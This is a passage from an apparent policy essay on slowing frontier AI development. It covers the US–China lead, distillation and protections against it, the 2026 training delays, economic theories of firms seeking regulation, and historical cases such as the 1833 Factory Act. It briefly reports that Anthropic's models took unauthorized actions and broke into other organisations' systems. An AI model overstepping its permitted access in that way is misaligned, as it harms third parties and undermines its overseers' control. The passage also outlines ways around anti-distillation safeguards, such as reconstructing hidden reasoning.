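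Followers also learn from leaders in ways other than distillation, so ChinaTalk suspects the total benefit exceeds 6.5 months. They can adopt methods the leaders have already shown to work, steal secrets, or buy the same training data and practice tasks a few months later at a much lower price. Sometimes followers only need to know that something can be done. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months despite limited public information. Several companies likewise built reasoning models soon after OpenAI released o1.

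ChinaTalk questions the objection that Chinese developers would manage well alone because they use their few chips more efficiently. It cites Epoch's Anson Ho, who sees little reason to expect a laboratory with less compute to find better algorithms faster. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments. Chinese researchers have found important efficiencies, such as a way for a model to handle long texts with less compute, but American companies can copy these too.

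The AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. With a lead of six months, the equation gives a year if r is about 0.2, so Chinese developers working alone would move at a fifth of the American pace. This implies much greater dependence than the half assumed above. The Project does not show how it arrived at a year, so the figure is best read as an informed judgement.

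### Whether protections against distillation will hold

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use classifiers to flag suspicious requests. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data. OpenAI reports that its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic also charges for requests that its model refuses, which makes failed attempts expensive. The new measures might cost Anthropic 5% to 7% of its revenue.

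These are the companies' own early figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved greatly when they trained on the reconstructions.

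Programming skill is especially hard to protect from copying. A customer who uses Claude to write software has to see the code and usually the steps Claude takes, such as editing files and running tests. A follower can learn from those steps without seeing the hidden reasoning, then run the code to check whether it works. Gaining this skill could also speed up the follower's own AI research.

If the protections hold, they give the leaders more room to slow down. Suppose the protections halve k to 1/28 and r stays at 0.5. The leader could then run at three-quarters pace indefinitely and keep its seven-month lead.

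But r may not stay at 0.5, because followers who can no longer copy have more reason to develop their own methods. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told staff in July that the company would not distil other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one reported reason was to avoid angering the White House, and Zhang also thought that distillation could narrow a company's gap with the leader but was unlikely to let it overtake. He accepted that ByteDance would fall behind for a while.

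ByteDance can afford that because it has other sources of income. Most Chinese developers are poorer, and the six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. In the short term, cutting off distillation probably helps the leaders more than it hurts them. Over several years, it could produce a more independent competitor. If a follower raised r to 0.75, a leader that had slowed to three-quarters of its pace would eventually lose its whole lead.

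### Limits on research and delays to release

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on research inputs, such as computing power, would erase a good part of the Americans' lead but probably not all of it.

The equation gives a similar answer if r is 0.5. Under the square-root assumption used earlier for the three invented companies, halving a leader's research compute slows it by 29%. The leader's seven-month lead would fall to about 4.6 months after a year and eventually to 2.9. But if the follower could move at more than 71% of the leader's normal pace on its own, it would eventually overtake the leader.

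None of this accounts for theft, and IFP writes that well-resourced state-backed attackers can currently steal model weights from American companies. A successful theft would erase most of the lead at once, however fast the leader was moving. For this reason, the AI Futures Project thinks that slowing development while rapidly improving security might even leave the United States further ahead once AI systems surpass humans.

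Delaying releases differs from slowing development because the leaders continue to develop at full speed. ChinaTalk reasons that if fast-following is worth about six months to Chinese developers, and American companies hold their models back for an extra six months, the Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. The balance between the two countries' developers might then change little.

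Suppose, in the equation, that a follower learns only from released models and that the leader starts holding each new model for six months before release. For the first six months the leader releases nothing new, and the follower's gap to the leader's best public model shrinks from seven months to about two, while its gap to the leader's best internal model grows to about eight. In the long run, the public gap returns to seven months and the internal gap reaches 13. Customers comparing products during those first months would think the leader had nearly lost its lead, even though its internal lead had grown.

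A leader that slowed down would lose sales in the meantime. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

Followers may also decide to slow down. The AI Futures Project suggests that China might adopt similar rules because it too wants AI development to be safe. According to Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race*, Chinese cooperation on safety is much more likely if the United States is comfortably ahead. If that is right, a slowdown that uses up most of the US lead could make China less likely to join.

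### Smaller American developers

Most of the discussion is about China, but a targeted rule would also leave smaller American developers free to catch up. They would have more time, and they might win customers who want something newer than the leaders' existing products. A company choosing a supplier is more likely to try a start-up's model when the established models have not changed for six months.

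But start-ups are fast-followers too. Many developers use distillation openly and with permission. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI offers business customers tools for it and that the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop its open-weight model Olmo 3. If the leaders release fewer models, or hide more of their models' reasoning to keep Chinese companies from copying it, small American developers also have less to learn from. They can build on Chinese open-weight models instead, which makes them less dependent on OpenAI and Anthropic, but they then depend on companies that are themselves copying the leaders.

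A slowdown could also make it harder for a start-up to sell its models. Halving research at the three invented companies would free 500 units of compute to add to the 900 that already serve customers. The start-up would then have to compete with models that are still better than its own and getting cheaper.

In September 2026, NPR reported that critics feared a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others were trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). This is plausible for a freeze on everyone, which would preserve the leaders' technological advantage while they kept selling to their existing customers. It is less plausible for a rule that binds only the leaders, because that gives everyone else time to catch up. Such a rule would strengthen the largest companies only if the harm to their competitors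 from cheaper services and the loss of models to learn from outweighed the benefit of the extra time.

How much a follower gains also depends on its own resources. A company with a few hundred chips cannot use six extra months to build a frontier model, though it may find a specialised market. A company with billions to spend could build one, but it may not want to. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, observes that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon have said they are comfortable with others leading at the frontier. Both companies have large investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would lose money if another developer overtook those two. But they still have teams working on advanced models and could change their minds if the leaders fell behind.

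### Staff, money and chips

A slowdown could also raise r by moving people and equipment to the followers. Researchers who want to work on the most capable systems might leave a company that has to hold back. Under the combined floors of 70% for customers and 25% for safety, company A in the earlier example could use only 50 of its 1,000 units of compute for capability research. An exempt company with 100 units that put 80% into this research would have 80 units for it, and so more to offer an ambitious researcher. Under a milder limit, A would still have far more compute for research, so few people would have a reason to move.

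Epoch AI lists researchers moving to laboratories with less compute as one way ideas spread, so a leading developer that loses a team also loses some of its secrets. This matters for China because more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, measured by papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference. Noahpinion warns that the Trump administration is already pushing Chinese researchers out of the country. Their departure would help Chinese developers even if no American company slowed down, so not every loss of talent would be due to a slowdown.

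Investors might also shift money from the leaders' next training runs to exempt companies, or decide that the whole industry had become less attractive. There is little evidence yet for either. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It announced its training delay 11 days later, so investors' willingness to buy those shares doesn't show how they would respond to a binding limit.

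If the leaders bought fewer chips because they could not use them for research, followers could buy more. Little would prevent this within the United States. Abroad, it would depend on export controls, which have several gaps listed by IFP: approved sales, smuggling, production by foreign factories for hidden Chinese customers, and rented access to data centres. The White House has claimed that Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, which it accessed through cloud services.

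In the autumn of 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals. Bloomberg reported that data centres in the region then had more capacity than they could rent out, and Reuters reported that the Chinese developer Zhipu had postponed releases because it could not get enough advanced chips. Idle chips therefore do not automatically reach followers. An American slowdown would be much safer for the American lead if combined with such controls, and IFP estimates that stricter ones could raise the advantage in compute from tenfold to well over a hundredfold.

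### When the limits end

Limits on research do not stop a company from buying chips. The AI Futures Project warns that a long international agreement could leave a lot of compute that isn't being used for capability research, and that AI might then advance extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. It had earlier proposed guarding against this with a deterrent called "mutually assured compute destruction". It worries less about an American slowdown, which it thinks could last about a year at most unless China slowed down too.

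Even a one-year limit could matter. Suppose a limit cuts capability research from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, as in Dean and Larsen's illustration, and the company doubles its stock of chips before the limit ends. If it then returns to 64%, its research compute immediately rises almost sevenfold. On the square-root assumption, its research moves about 2.6 times as fast as it did just before the limit ended.

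Once the limit was lifted, a leading company would progress no faster than if the limit had never existed, because without it the company would have bought the same chips and used them for research throughout. Stored ideas and training data could make it somewhat faster for a while, but it would only be catching up to the level it would otherwise have reached. The danger comes from the abrupt change, since safety teams and governments that had adapted to the slower pace would have much less time between models. A government could reduce this danger by raising the limit in steps. The jump would also be smaller if companies bought fewer chips during the slowdown, though followers might then get some of those chips.

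Followers' plans also depend on how long they expect the limits on the leaders to last. They have reason to invest in reaching the frontier if they expect the limits to last for years, but an expensive attempt to overtake may not pay off if they expect the leaders to suddenly speed up again after six months, particularly because even the best models quickly lose their value.

### The delays of 2026

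The leading companies slowed parts of their work several times in 2026 without a law requiring it, so their rivals' actions can be examined. After OpenAI's pause in July, Anthropic stopped some of its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. It also halted outside tests of those models' hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. At the end of November, Anthropic announced it would postpone its next pretraining run.

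By August, Siegler was comparing the situation to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the comparison was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement. There was also no rule against overtaking, and other developers kept releasing models.

Zhipu published GLM-5.3 in late summer. The company said the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, slightly above Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, though nobody had independently confirmed the result. By late November, Moonshot had followed Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. That same month, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

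None of these releases shows that a rival took advantage of a delay. Training and testing a large model takes months, so most of the decisions behind the November releases probably came before OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and all of them came before Anthropic announced its postponement. Chinese developers also faced tighter chip rules and stronger protections against distillation that autumn, which could explain why they fell further behind even if slower progress by the leading American developers otherwise helped them.

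The delays were also too short to have a measurable effect on the lead over Chinese developers. In the equation with r at 0.5, a leader that stopped all progress for six weeks would lose about 1.3 months of its lead, and published estimates of the Chinese lag differ by several times that amount. Anthropic is continuing its other research, and Lifland's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days implies a far smaller loss. A few weeks could still decide which American leader releases the best model first. Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*, a Ukrainian news report, relays Amodei's view that these companies are only a few months apart.

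Rivals might also become more careful. Amodei argues that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, job applicants mention it to the companies they turn down, and those companies then take more interest in it. He calls this a "Race to the Top". *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as the second of the leading laboratories to disclose such a pause. This is weak evidence for Amodei's argument, because Anthropic had just discovered that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems, so it had reason to pause whatever OpenAI did.

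Amodei has said Anthropic may postpone the run again if its safety work is not good enough by January. A delay of several more months would be a better test of how rivals respond, because they would have time to change their own training plans.

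## Why a company might want its whole industry slowed

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival, so few do it for long. Economic theory offers four explanations for why a company would instead ask the government to slow everyone, itself included. The company may be in a race it would rather not run. A limit on everyone may raise prices. A rule may raise the company's costs but raise its competitors' costs more. Or the company may expect a harsher law or a public backlash if it offers nothing. Several of these can be true of the same company at once.

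### A race nobody can leave alone

AI companies themselves usually describe a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all slowed down but nobody gains by slowing down alone. This explanation assumes that going faster raises a company's chance of winning, that it also raises the chance of a disaster that would ruin the winner along with everyone else, and that no company can make its rivals keep a promise to slow down.

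Suppose two equal companies compete for a prize worth 100. The winner's AI causes a disaster 40% of the time if the winner raced and 10% of the time if it slowed down. A disaster leaves both companies with nothing. When both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a company that races against a slower rival wins 80% of the time. Since the racing company has a 60% chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, its expected payoff is 80% × 60% × 100, or 48.

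| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A 45, B 45 | A 18, B 48 |
| A races | A 48, B 18 | A 30, B 30 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and expect 30, although each could expect 45 if both slowed down.

A fine of 13 for racing would make slowing down the better choice whatever the rival did. A fine of 5 would work only if the companies trusted each other to slow down. If A expected B to slow down, A would do the same, because slowing down would bring it 45 and racing only 43. If A expected B to race, it would race too. A company that wants everyone to slow down therefore has reason to ask for inspections and heavy penalties.

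Whether companies face this problem depends on how much racing improves their chances of winning. If a company racing against a slower rival won only 70% of the time, its expected payoff would be 42, and two companies that trusted each other would slow down without any law. A company that says it cannot slow down alone is therefore claiming that its rivals are close behind and that a little extra speed could decide the race.

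*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team decides how much safety to give up. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

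Suppose first that no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team cuts its safety level s slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also adds risk to the 1/n of races the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, teams choose full safety.

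With two teams, and with μ and enmity (e) both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would be if both chose full safety. But if only one team chose full safety while the other stayed at 0.5, the safer team would win just one race in eight, and its expected payoff would fall to 0.125. Raising the number of teams to five raises the chance of disaster to 80%, while halving the enmity between two teams lowers it to zero. A company that thinks its rivals are reckless or malign is in the high-enmity case, so it has more reason both to race and to want a rule that slows the whole industry.

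The race becomes more dangerous when both teams know each other's capabilities. In the same example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts more corners. Publishing each company's total computing power as part of a slowdown would show the companies how close they were to each other. This would do little harm under a binding limit, since the companies could no longer choose to go faster, but a law that required disclosure without any limit might make the race worse.

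Armstrong and colleagues model a single race with one winner, in which all the teams agree about the risk. Real companies disagree about the risk, and a company that overestimates it will ask for an unnecessary rule. Armstrong and colleagues also find that having fewer teams makes the race safer in most cases, and they suggest encouraging teams to merge, which would also benefit companies already in the race.

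A race can also waste money even when it carries no risk of disaster. Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, modelled identical companies that each pay for a chance to finish an invention first. A company that spends more raises its own chance of winning partly by lowering the others' chances, and it ignores their loss. For any fixed number of companies, each therefore spends more on research than would be best for society.

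Suppose two companies compete for a prize of 100, and their chances of winning are in proportion to what they spend. If both spend 10, each expects a profit of 40. A company that raises its spending to 30 wins three quarters of the time and expects 45. If its rival does the same, each expects 20.

Loury's model assumes that companies pay all their research costs at the start. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, assumed instead that companies keep paying until one of them wins. With this one change, each company spends more when it has more rivals, not less as Loury found, but the companies still overspend. AI companies pay for research year after year, so Lee and Wilde's model probably describes them better.

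The result assumes that the winner's profit equals the benefit to society. If customers gain far more from a better model than its developer earns, the public may want research to go faster than the companies would jointly choose. A slowdown could then leave customers worse off, even if the companies sincerely want to escape an expensive race.

### Limits that raise prices

Suppose two companies sell the same product at a price of 100 minus the total number of units sold, and each unit costs them 10. If each chooses the quantity that earns it the most profit, given what the other sells, each sells 30 units at a price of 40 and makes a profit of 900. If a law limits each to 22.5 units, each company's profit rises to 1,012.50 because customers pay 55 per unit instead of 40.

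The companies would struggle to arrange this themselves. If one kept its promise to sell 22.5 units, the other could break its own, sell 33.75 and earn 1,139. Competition law also generally forbids such agreements. A legal limit removes both obstacles. This explanation therefore requires only that the limit restrict what the companies sell and that nobody else can make up the shortfall.

In 1975 James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock used reasoning of this kind to explain why governments usually restricted pollution directly, when most economists would have taxed it. According to Yohe's summary in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, they argued that polluting companies prefer direct limits and have the means to press politicians for them. In the example, a tax of 22.50 per unit would reduce sales by exactly as much as the legal limit and also raise the price to 55, but each company would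 earn only 506, and the government would collect 1,012.50. *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation* (Maloney and McCormick, 1982) went further, arguing that polluters may have reason to support even inefficient controls, because controls on pollution can restrict output.

The gain disappears if a third company with the same costs enters the market and the limit does not cover it. The new company's best choice is also to sell 22.5 units, which lowers the price to 32.50 and leaves each company with a profit of 506, the same as three companies would earn with no limit.

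In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler explained why American oil refiners wanted limits on imports instead of money. The limits cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer. Stigler concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

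A group of AI companies that wanted a slowdown to raise prices would therefore want it to cover trailing competitors too, or at least to make it harder for new ones to enter the market. A targeted rule that left open-weight and foreign developers free to catch up would undermine that goal.

Slowing research also differs from cutting output, because none of the proposed limits would stop a company from selling the models it already has. A customer floor would leave companies with more to sell, the opposite of a production limit's effect.

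Companies could still profit by spending less on research. Suppose each of the two companies earns 900 before research costs, spends 300 on research and keeps 600, and a rule then halves research spending. If the research only moved customers between the two companies, sales stay the same and each keeps 750. But if it attracted new customers, demand may weaken. If the price falls to 90 minus total sales, each company earns 711 before research costs and keeps 561, less than it kept without the rule. This explanation is strongest in a mature market where companies mainly take customers from each other. It is weaker for AI companies whose revenue grows because better models can do more kinds of work.

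### Costs that fall harder on rivals

A company may support an expensive rule because the rule is even more expensive for its competitors. In the same two-company market, suppose a rule raises one company's cost per unit from 10 to 12 and its rival's from 10 to 20. The rival's sales fall from 30 units to 24, the price rises from 40 to 44, and the first company's sales rise from 30 units to 32. The first company's profit rises from 900 to 1,024, while the rival's falls to 576.

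In this market, a company gains only if the rule adds more than twice as much to its rival's costs as to its own. If the rule raised both companies' costs to 12, each would earn 860 and both would oppose it on financial grounds.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) analyses a market with one dominant company and many small ones. The dominant company gains if its rivals' higher costs raise the price it can charge by more than its own average cost rises. This is more likely when customers keep buying at higher prices. Salop and Scheffman argue that, unlike predatory pricing, in which a company sells cheaply to drive others out, raising rivals' costs pays immediately, works even if the rivals stay in business, and doesn't require large reserves. For example, a compulsory product standard may exclude competitors at almost no cost to a company that already meets it.

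They also find that a rule can increase the whole industry's profits even when it raises every firm's costs equally, provided newcomers cannot enter. This happens if customers buy nearly as much as before and the rule adds more to the cost of an extra unit than to the average cost.

Audits and paperwork, the usual examples in AI, are mostly fixed costs. Hviid and Olczak write in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory has concentrated on variable costs, which rise with output. A fixed cost of 100 for each of the two companies would leave sales and prices unchanged and reduce each company's profit to 800. Such a cost helps a company only if it keeps another company out of the market.

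Even then, the rule may not pay. To keep out a third company that would earn 506, it has to cost each company slightly more than that, for example 510. The two existing companies would then keep 390 each, less than the 506 they would each earn by letting the newcomer in. The rule would pay if it kept out three newcomers, because five companies would earn only 225 each. It would also pay if the newcomers were much weaker than the existing companies, or if the rule were stricter for new companies than for established ones.

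*Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), a column in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, accuses Amodei of trying to raise rivals' costs. Anthropic offered to admit outside evaluators permanently and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. According to the column, this burden becomes a competitive advantage once the state extends it to everyone else.

The arithmetic supports this only if the burden is heavier for the competitors. If a company accepts a cost of 12 while its rival stays at 10, its profit falls from 900 to 822. If the government then extends the rule to the rival, the company's profit rises to 860, which recovers about half of the loss. Il Foglio would need to show that evaluators cost other companies considerably more than they cost Anthropic, and it offers no evidence of this.

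Whether a slowdown raises rivals' costs depends on the rule. The largest of the three invented companies could support a customer floor to raise its rivals' costs. But a waiting period would slow the company with the best in-house research tools the most, so if that company asks for one, a wish to burden its rivals is a poor explanation.

### Heading off something worse

A company may also support a rule it dislikes because it prefers the rule to the likely alternative. This explanation assumes that the company expects an outcome worse than the rule if it does nothing, and that supporting the rule makes that outcome less likely.

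Suppose a company thinks there is a 40% chance of a harsh law that would cost it 500, so its expected loss is 200. A mild rule would cost 100 and reduce the chance of the harsh law to 10%, for a total expected loss of 150, so the company should support it. If the mild rule reduced the chance only to 25%, the total would be 225 and the company should not support it. A company can therefore change its mind about a bill when an election or an accident changes the odds of a stricter one, even if its view of AI's dangers stays the same.

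A company might also accept a fairly strict federal law if it replaced several state laws, particularly if more states were about to add their own. A company that sells throughout the United States, for example, will soon have to follow New York's rules for reporting incidents as well as California's.

A company may also prefer regulation to the risk of lawsuits. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), recalls that before federal statutes regulated pollution in the United States, unpredictable judges sometimes shut polluters down under the common law, which courts develop case by case. Environmentalists preferred federal statutes because they could lobby once in Washington instead of in 50 state capitals. For companies, uniform federal standards offered more certainty and also discouraged newcomers. An AI company might likewise accept costly duties if fulfilling them protected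 it from claims for damages.

A careful company might also want its rivals restrained because an accident at one developer could turn voters and customers against the whole industry. It would want a rule that actually made those rivals more careful, whereas a company that only wants to stop a harsher bill needs a rule that satisfies legislators, whether or not it makes anyone safer.

### Regulatory capture, bootleggers and Baptists

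A company that wants a rule still has to get it through a legislature. Stigler treated regulation as something industries demand and politicians supply. Industries may seek subsidies, control over new competitors, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. They often succeed because a rule may be worth a great deal to a few companies while costing each voter too little to make learning about it worthwhile.

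Stigler claimed that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". People now associate this idea with "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the term does not appear in his article. In everyday use, it also covers a regulator that starts out independent and gradually comes to serve the industry it supervises.

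Cary Coglianese writes in ProMarket that Stigler's 1971 article rightly showed how strongly business influences regulation but overstated the case. Companies in the same industry often want different rules. Soon afterward, the United States abolished many of the controls that had protected established airlines and trucking companies, and it adopted consumer and environmental laws that business had not asked for. Stigler himself noted that small companies have more influence in politics than their market share would give them. Under the oil import system, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8%. The exemptions for small developers in American AI laws fit this pattern, so a leading AI company that asks for regulation cannot count on getting the version it wants.

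Sam Peltzman later softened the theory. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he argues that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still weaken competition. Drug approval and the American bank reforms of 2010 both imposed costs that large companies could bear more easily than small ones.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained how selfish and moral supporters of a regulation can help each other. As a government economist in the 1970s, he had expected companies to oppose costly regulations, but found that some were afraid he would succeed in abolishing them. He compared these companies to bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally and gain when the law closes legal bars and shops on Sundays. Baptists support the same law on moral grounds, which gives politicians a respectable reason to vote for it, while bootleggers may help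 pay for election campaigns.

The two groups agree only while the details suit both. As Yandle notes, bootleggers want a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it. His best example is a 1977 American law that required every new coal power station to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the law. So did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because it gave power stations less reason to buy cleaner coal from the west.

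Il Foglio applies the idea to Amodei, saying that he is both the preacher and the bootlegger. That is possible, since a chief executive can fear a technology and also expect to profit from restricting it. But this reading leaves out the safety researchers and nonprofits that want a slowdown and don't sell AI models. In Yandle's account, the Baptists also watch whether officials enforce the law. Independent supporters can do the same for AI laws, and they may notice if a bill's details serve the companies more than safety.

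### What a motive can and cannot tell us

A rule can be good even if the companies that support it have selfish motives. In the table of two racing companies, each cares only about its own expected profit, yet a law that slowed both would reduce the chance of disaster from 40% to 10%. Yohe makes a similar point about pollution. Economic research on regulation under uncertainty had found that direct limits are sometimes better than taxes, so companies that wanted limits to increase their profits could still be asking for the right policy.

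A sincere motive doesn't make a rule good, either. The United States required catalytic converters to clean car exhaust, but the converters needed unleaded petrol, which cost more. Yandle writes that some drivers used leaded petrol anyway, which ruined the converters, and he argues that the cars ended up polluting more than they would have with slightly modified engines. A slowdown that people support out of real fear could fail in a similar way, for example by sending the most dangerous research to developers with weaker security.

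A company's motive matters more when the public has to rely on its word. Outsiders cannot see everything a frontier developer sees, so its request for a slowdown may be evidence that the danger is real. That evidence is weaker if the company would have made the same request even without the danger.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is serious, and that a company would be 80% likely to ask for a slowdown if the danger were serious. Suppose also that a slowdown would raise the company's profits, so it would be 70% likely to ask even if the danger were minor. Its request should then raise the official's estimate only to 22%. If a slowdown would instead be expensive for the company, so that it would be only 10% likely to ask if the danger were minor, the request should raise the estimate to 67%.

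### How to tell the explanations apart

Nobody can observe a motive directly, but each explanation predicts different behaviour.

| | Escaping a race | Raising prices | Burdening rivals | Avoiding something worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the rule binds most | All serious competitors, itself included | Everyone, newcomers most | Its rivals | Nobody severely |
| Has it slowed down alone? | Briefly, if at all | No | Only where this is cheap | Yes, in cheap and visible ways |
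| Who opposes the rule | Companies that doubt the danger or expect to win | Customers and newcomers | The rivals that would lose most | People who want a stricter law |
| Details it lobbies for | Inspections and heavy penalties | Limits on sales, barriers to entry | Standards it already meets | One national law, protection from lawsuits |
| Share prices | Up for all, if investors think the race wasteful or dangerous | Up for established companies | Up for the company, down for rivals | Up, if investors had feared worse |

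The actual burden of a rule is usually the most informative of these signs, and outsiders can often estimate it. They need to compare the company's burden with its rivals' after prices have changed, because a company can lose something under a rule and gain more. Yandle gives the example of the timber company Weyerhaeuser in the early 1990s, when the American government protected the northern spotted owl. Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but the restrictions also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers. Timber prices soared, and the company's quarterly profit rose by 81%.

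If a company that wants a slowdown is caught in a race, slowing down alone would set it back a great deal and change little. Its failure to do so, which critics often question, is therefore almost no evidence about its sincerity. A large slowdown that it does undertake alone is better evidence, because a company interested only in higher prices or weaker rivals has no reason to give up months of progress. The size of the sacrifice matters because such a company might still give up a few days to improve its reputation.

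Opposition to a rule is harder to interpret. A rival may object because the rule would hurt it more than its competitors, because it doubts the danger, or because it hopes to overtake the leader. If most of the leading companies support a rule, they are probably not using it against each other, but they may be using it against smaller companies. If the loudest critics are safety campaigners who call the rule too weak, the companies that support it may be trying to prevent a stricter one.

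The details of a bill can show whom it is meant to help. Stigler found that in the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of freight if they served two or more railway stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. The lower limit protected railways, because a truck that served two stations could compete for freight between them. A limit meant to protect roads would not depend on the number of stations. Yandle looks for similar signs, such as rules that prescribe a particular technology or are stricter for new plants than for existing ones. In a law to slow AI, one such sign would be a baseline date that suited a company's latest purchase of chips.

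A company that asks for a cap on research computing but opposes a tax that would slow research equally may be protecting its profits. This is weaker evidence, because almost every company opposes taxes, including those that sincerely want to slow down.

Share prices reflect how investors expect a rule to affect profits. In the two-company market, the limit on sales raises a company's profit by 12.5%, and the unequal cost increase raises it by 13.8%, so it would be hard to tell the two apart from that company's share price alone. The test has to include competitors, because the rival's profit rises by 12.5% under the sales limit but falls by 36% under the unequal cost increase.

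Evidence from share prices is less clear. Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, studied American limits on textile workers' exposure to cotton dust. No single event in the rule's history moved the companies' shares significantly. Taken together, the events suggested that investors expected the rule to harm the companies or leave them unaffected, with a best estimate of a 23% fall in market value. Hughes and colleagues found no advantage for larger cotton companies, contrary to Maloney and McCormick's earlier results.

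Economists disagree this much about a textile rule, so studying AI share prices will not settle the question quickly. Investors often expect a rule long before a government announces it, so the price may barely move on the day. Other news also makes the effect hard to isolate. Anthropic's training delay, for example, coincided with Amodei's second essay. Google's share price also depends on advertising, which could easily hide a small change in what investors expect the company to earn from AI.

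## Past cases: factories, meat and cigarettes

Share prices reflect only what investors expect a rule to do. For older rules, historians can also study what happened afterwards, and for tobacco they can read a company's private documents. British textile mills, Chicago meat packers and American cigarette makers all faced industry-wide rules, and critics have accused the largest firms in each group of using those rules for their own benefit.

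### British textile mills, 1833

Britain's Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine. It capped work at 48 hours a week for children aged nine to 12, and at 12 hours a day and 69 hours a week for teenagers under 18.

Many mill owners had been fighting a stricter bill, backed by reformers, that would have limited everyone under 18 to a ten-hour day. Adult spinners could not work without young assistants, so the bill would in effect have stopped the machines after ten hours. The Act that Parliament passed instead let a mill employ two sets of children in turn and keep its adults at work for longer. Owners who accepted the Act for this reason were trying to avoid the ten-hour limit.

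Marvel (1977), in *Factory Regulation*, also proposes a competitive motive. He argues that limits on children's hours hurt water-powered mills more than steam-powered ones. The owners of large steam mills could then gain from the Act even though it bound them too.

The difference arises partly because rivers are less reliable than steam engines. Suppose the owners of two mills each want to run them for 69 hours a week. The steam mill can do this in six days of 11.5 hours. The water mill loses a day to drought or flood, so it has to run for 13.8 hours on each of the other five. A legal limit of 12 hours a day would cut the water mill to 60 hours and reduce its output by 13%, but would not affect the steam mill. An allowance for making up lost time, which factory laws of the period often included, would narrow the gap.

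*The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, reports that mill workers frequently put in extra hours without extra pay to make up for stoppages. Children were treated worst where they had to keep pace with men who worked irregularly. Owners long considered water power cheaper than steam, but many preferred steam because it was constant.

Water mills also depended more on children. *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) finds no reliable national figures, but records from individual districts and factories suggest that in 1835 children's share of the workforce was 50% to 200% higher in water mills than in steam mills. The low end implies that children made up about 21% of workers in water mills and 14% in steam mills. Many water mills stood in remote valleys, where an owner would have struggled to find a second set of children.

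So Marvel is probably right that the burden was unequal, but this does not prove that steam-mill owners supported the Act for that reason. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, small mills and water mills were the worst in every respect, so a law written purely out of concern for children would also have hit them hardest. Competition from steam was already driving them out of business, so their later disappearance is weak evidence of the Act's effect.

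Silk mills also complicate the story. They employed a larger proportion of children than other textile mills, yet Parliament exempted them from most of the limits on child labour. *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* suggests that legislators hesitated to restrict child labour where an industry depended on it. Water mill owners could have made a similar plea but got no such exemption.

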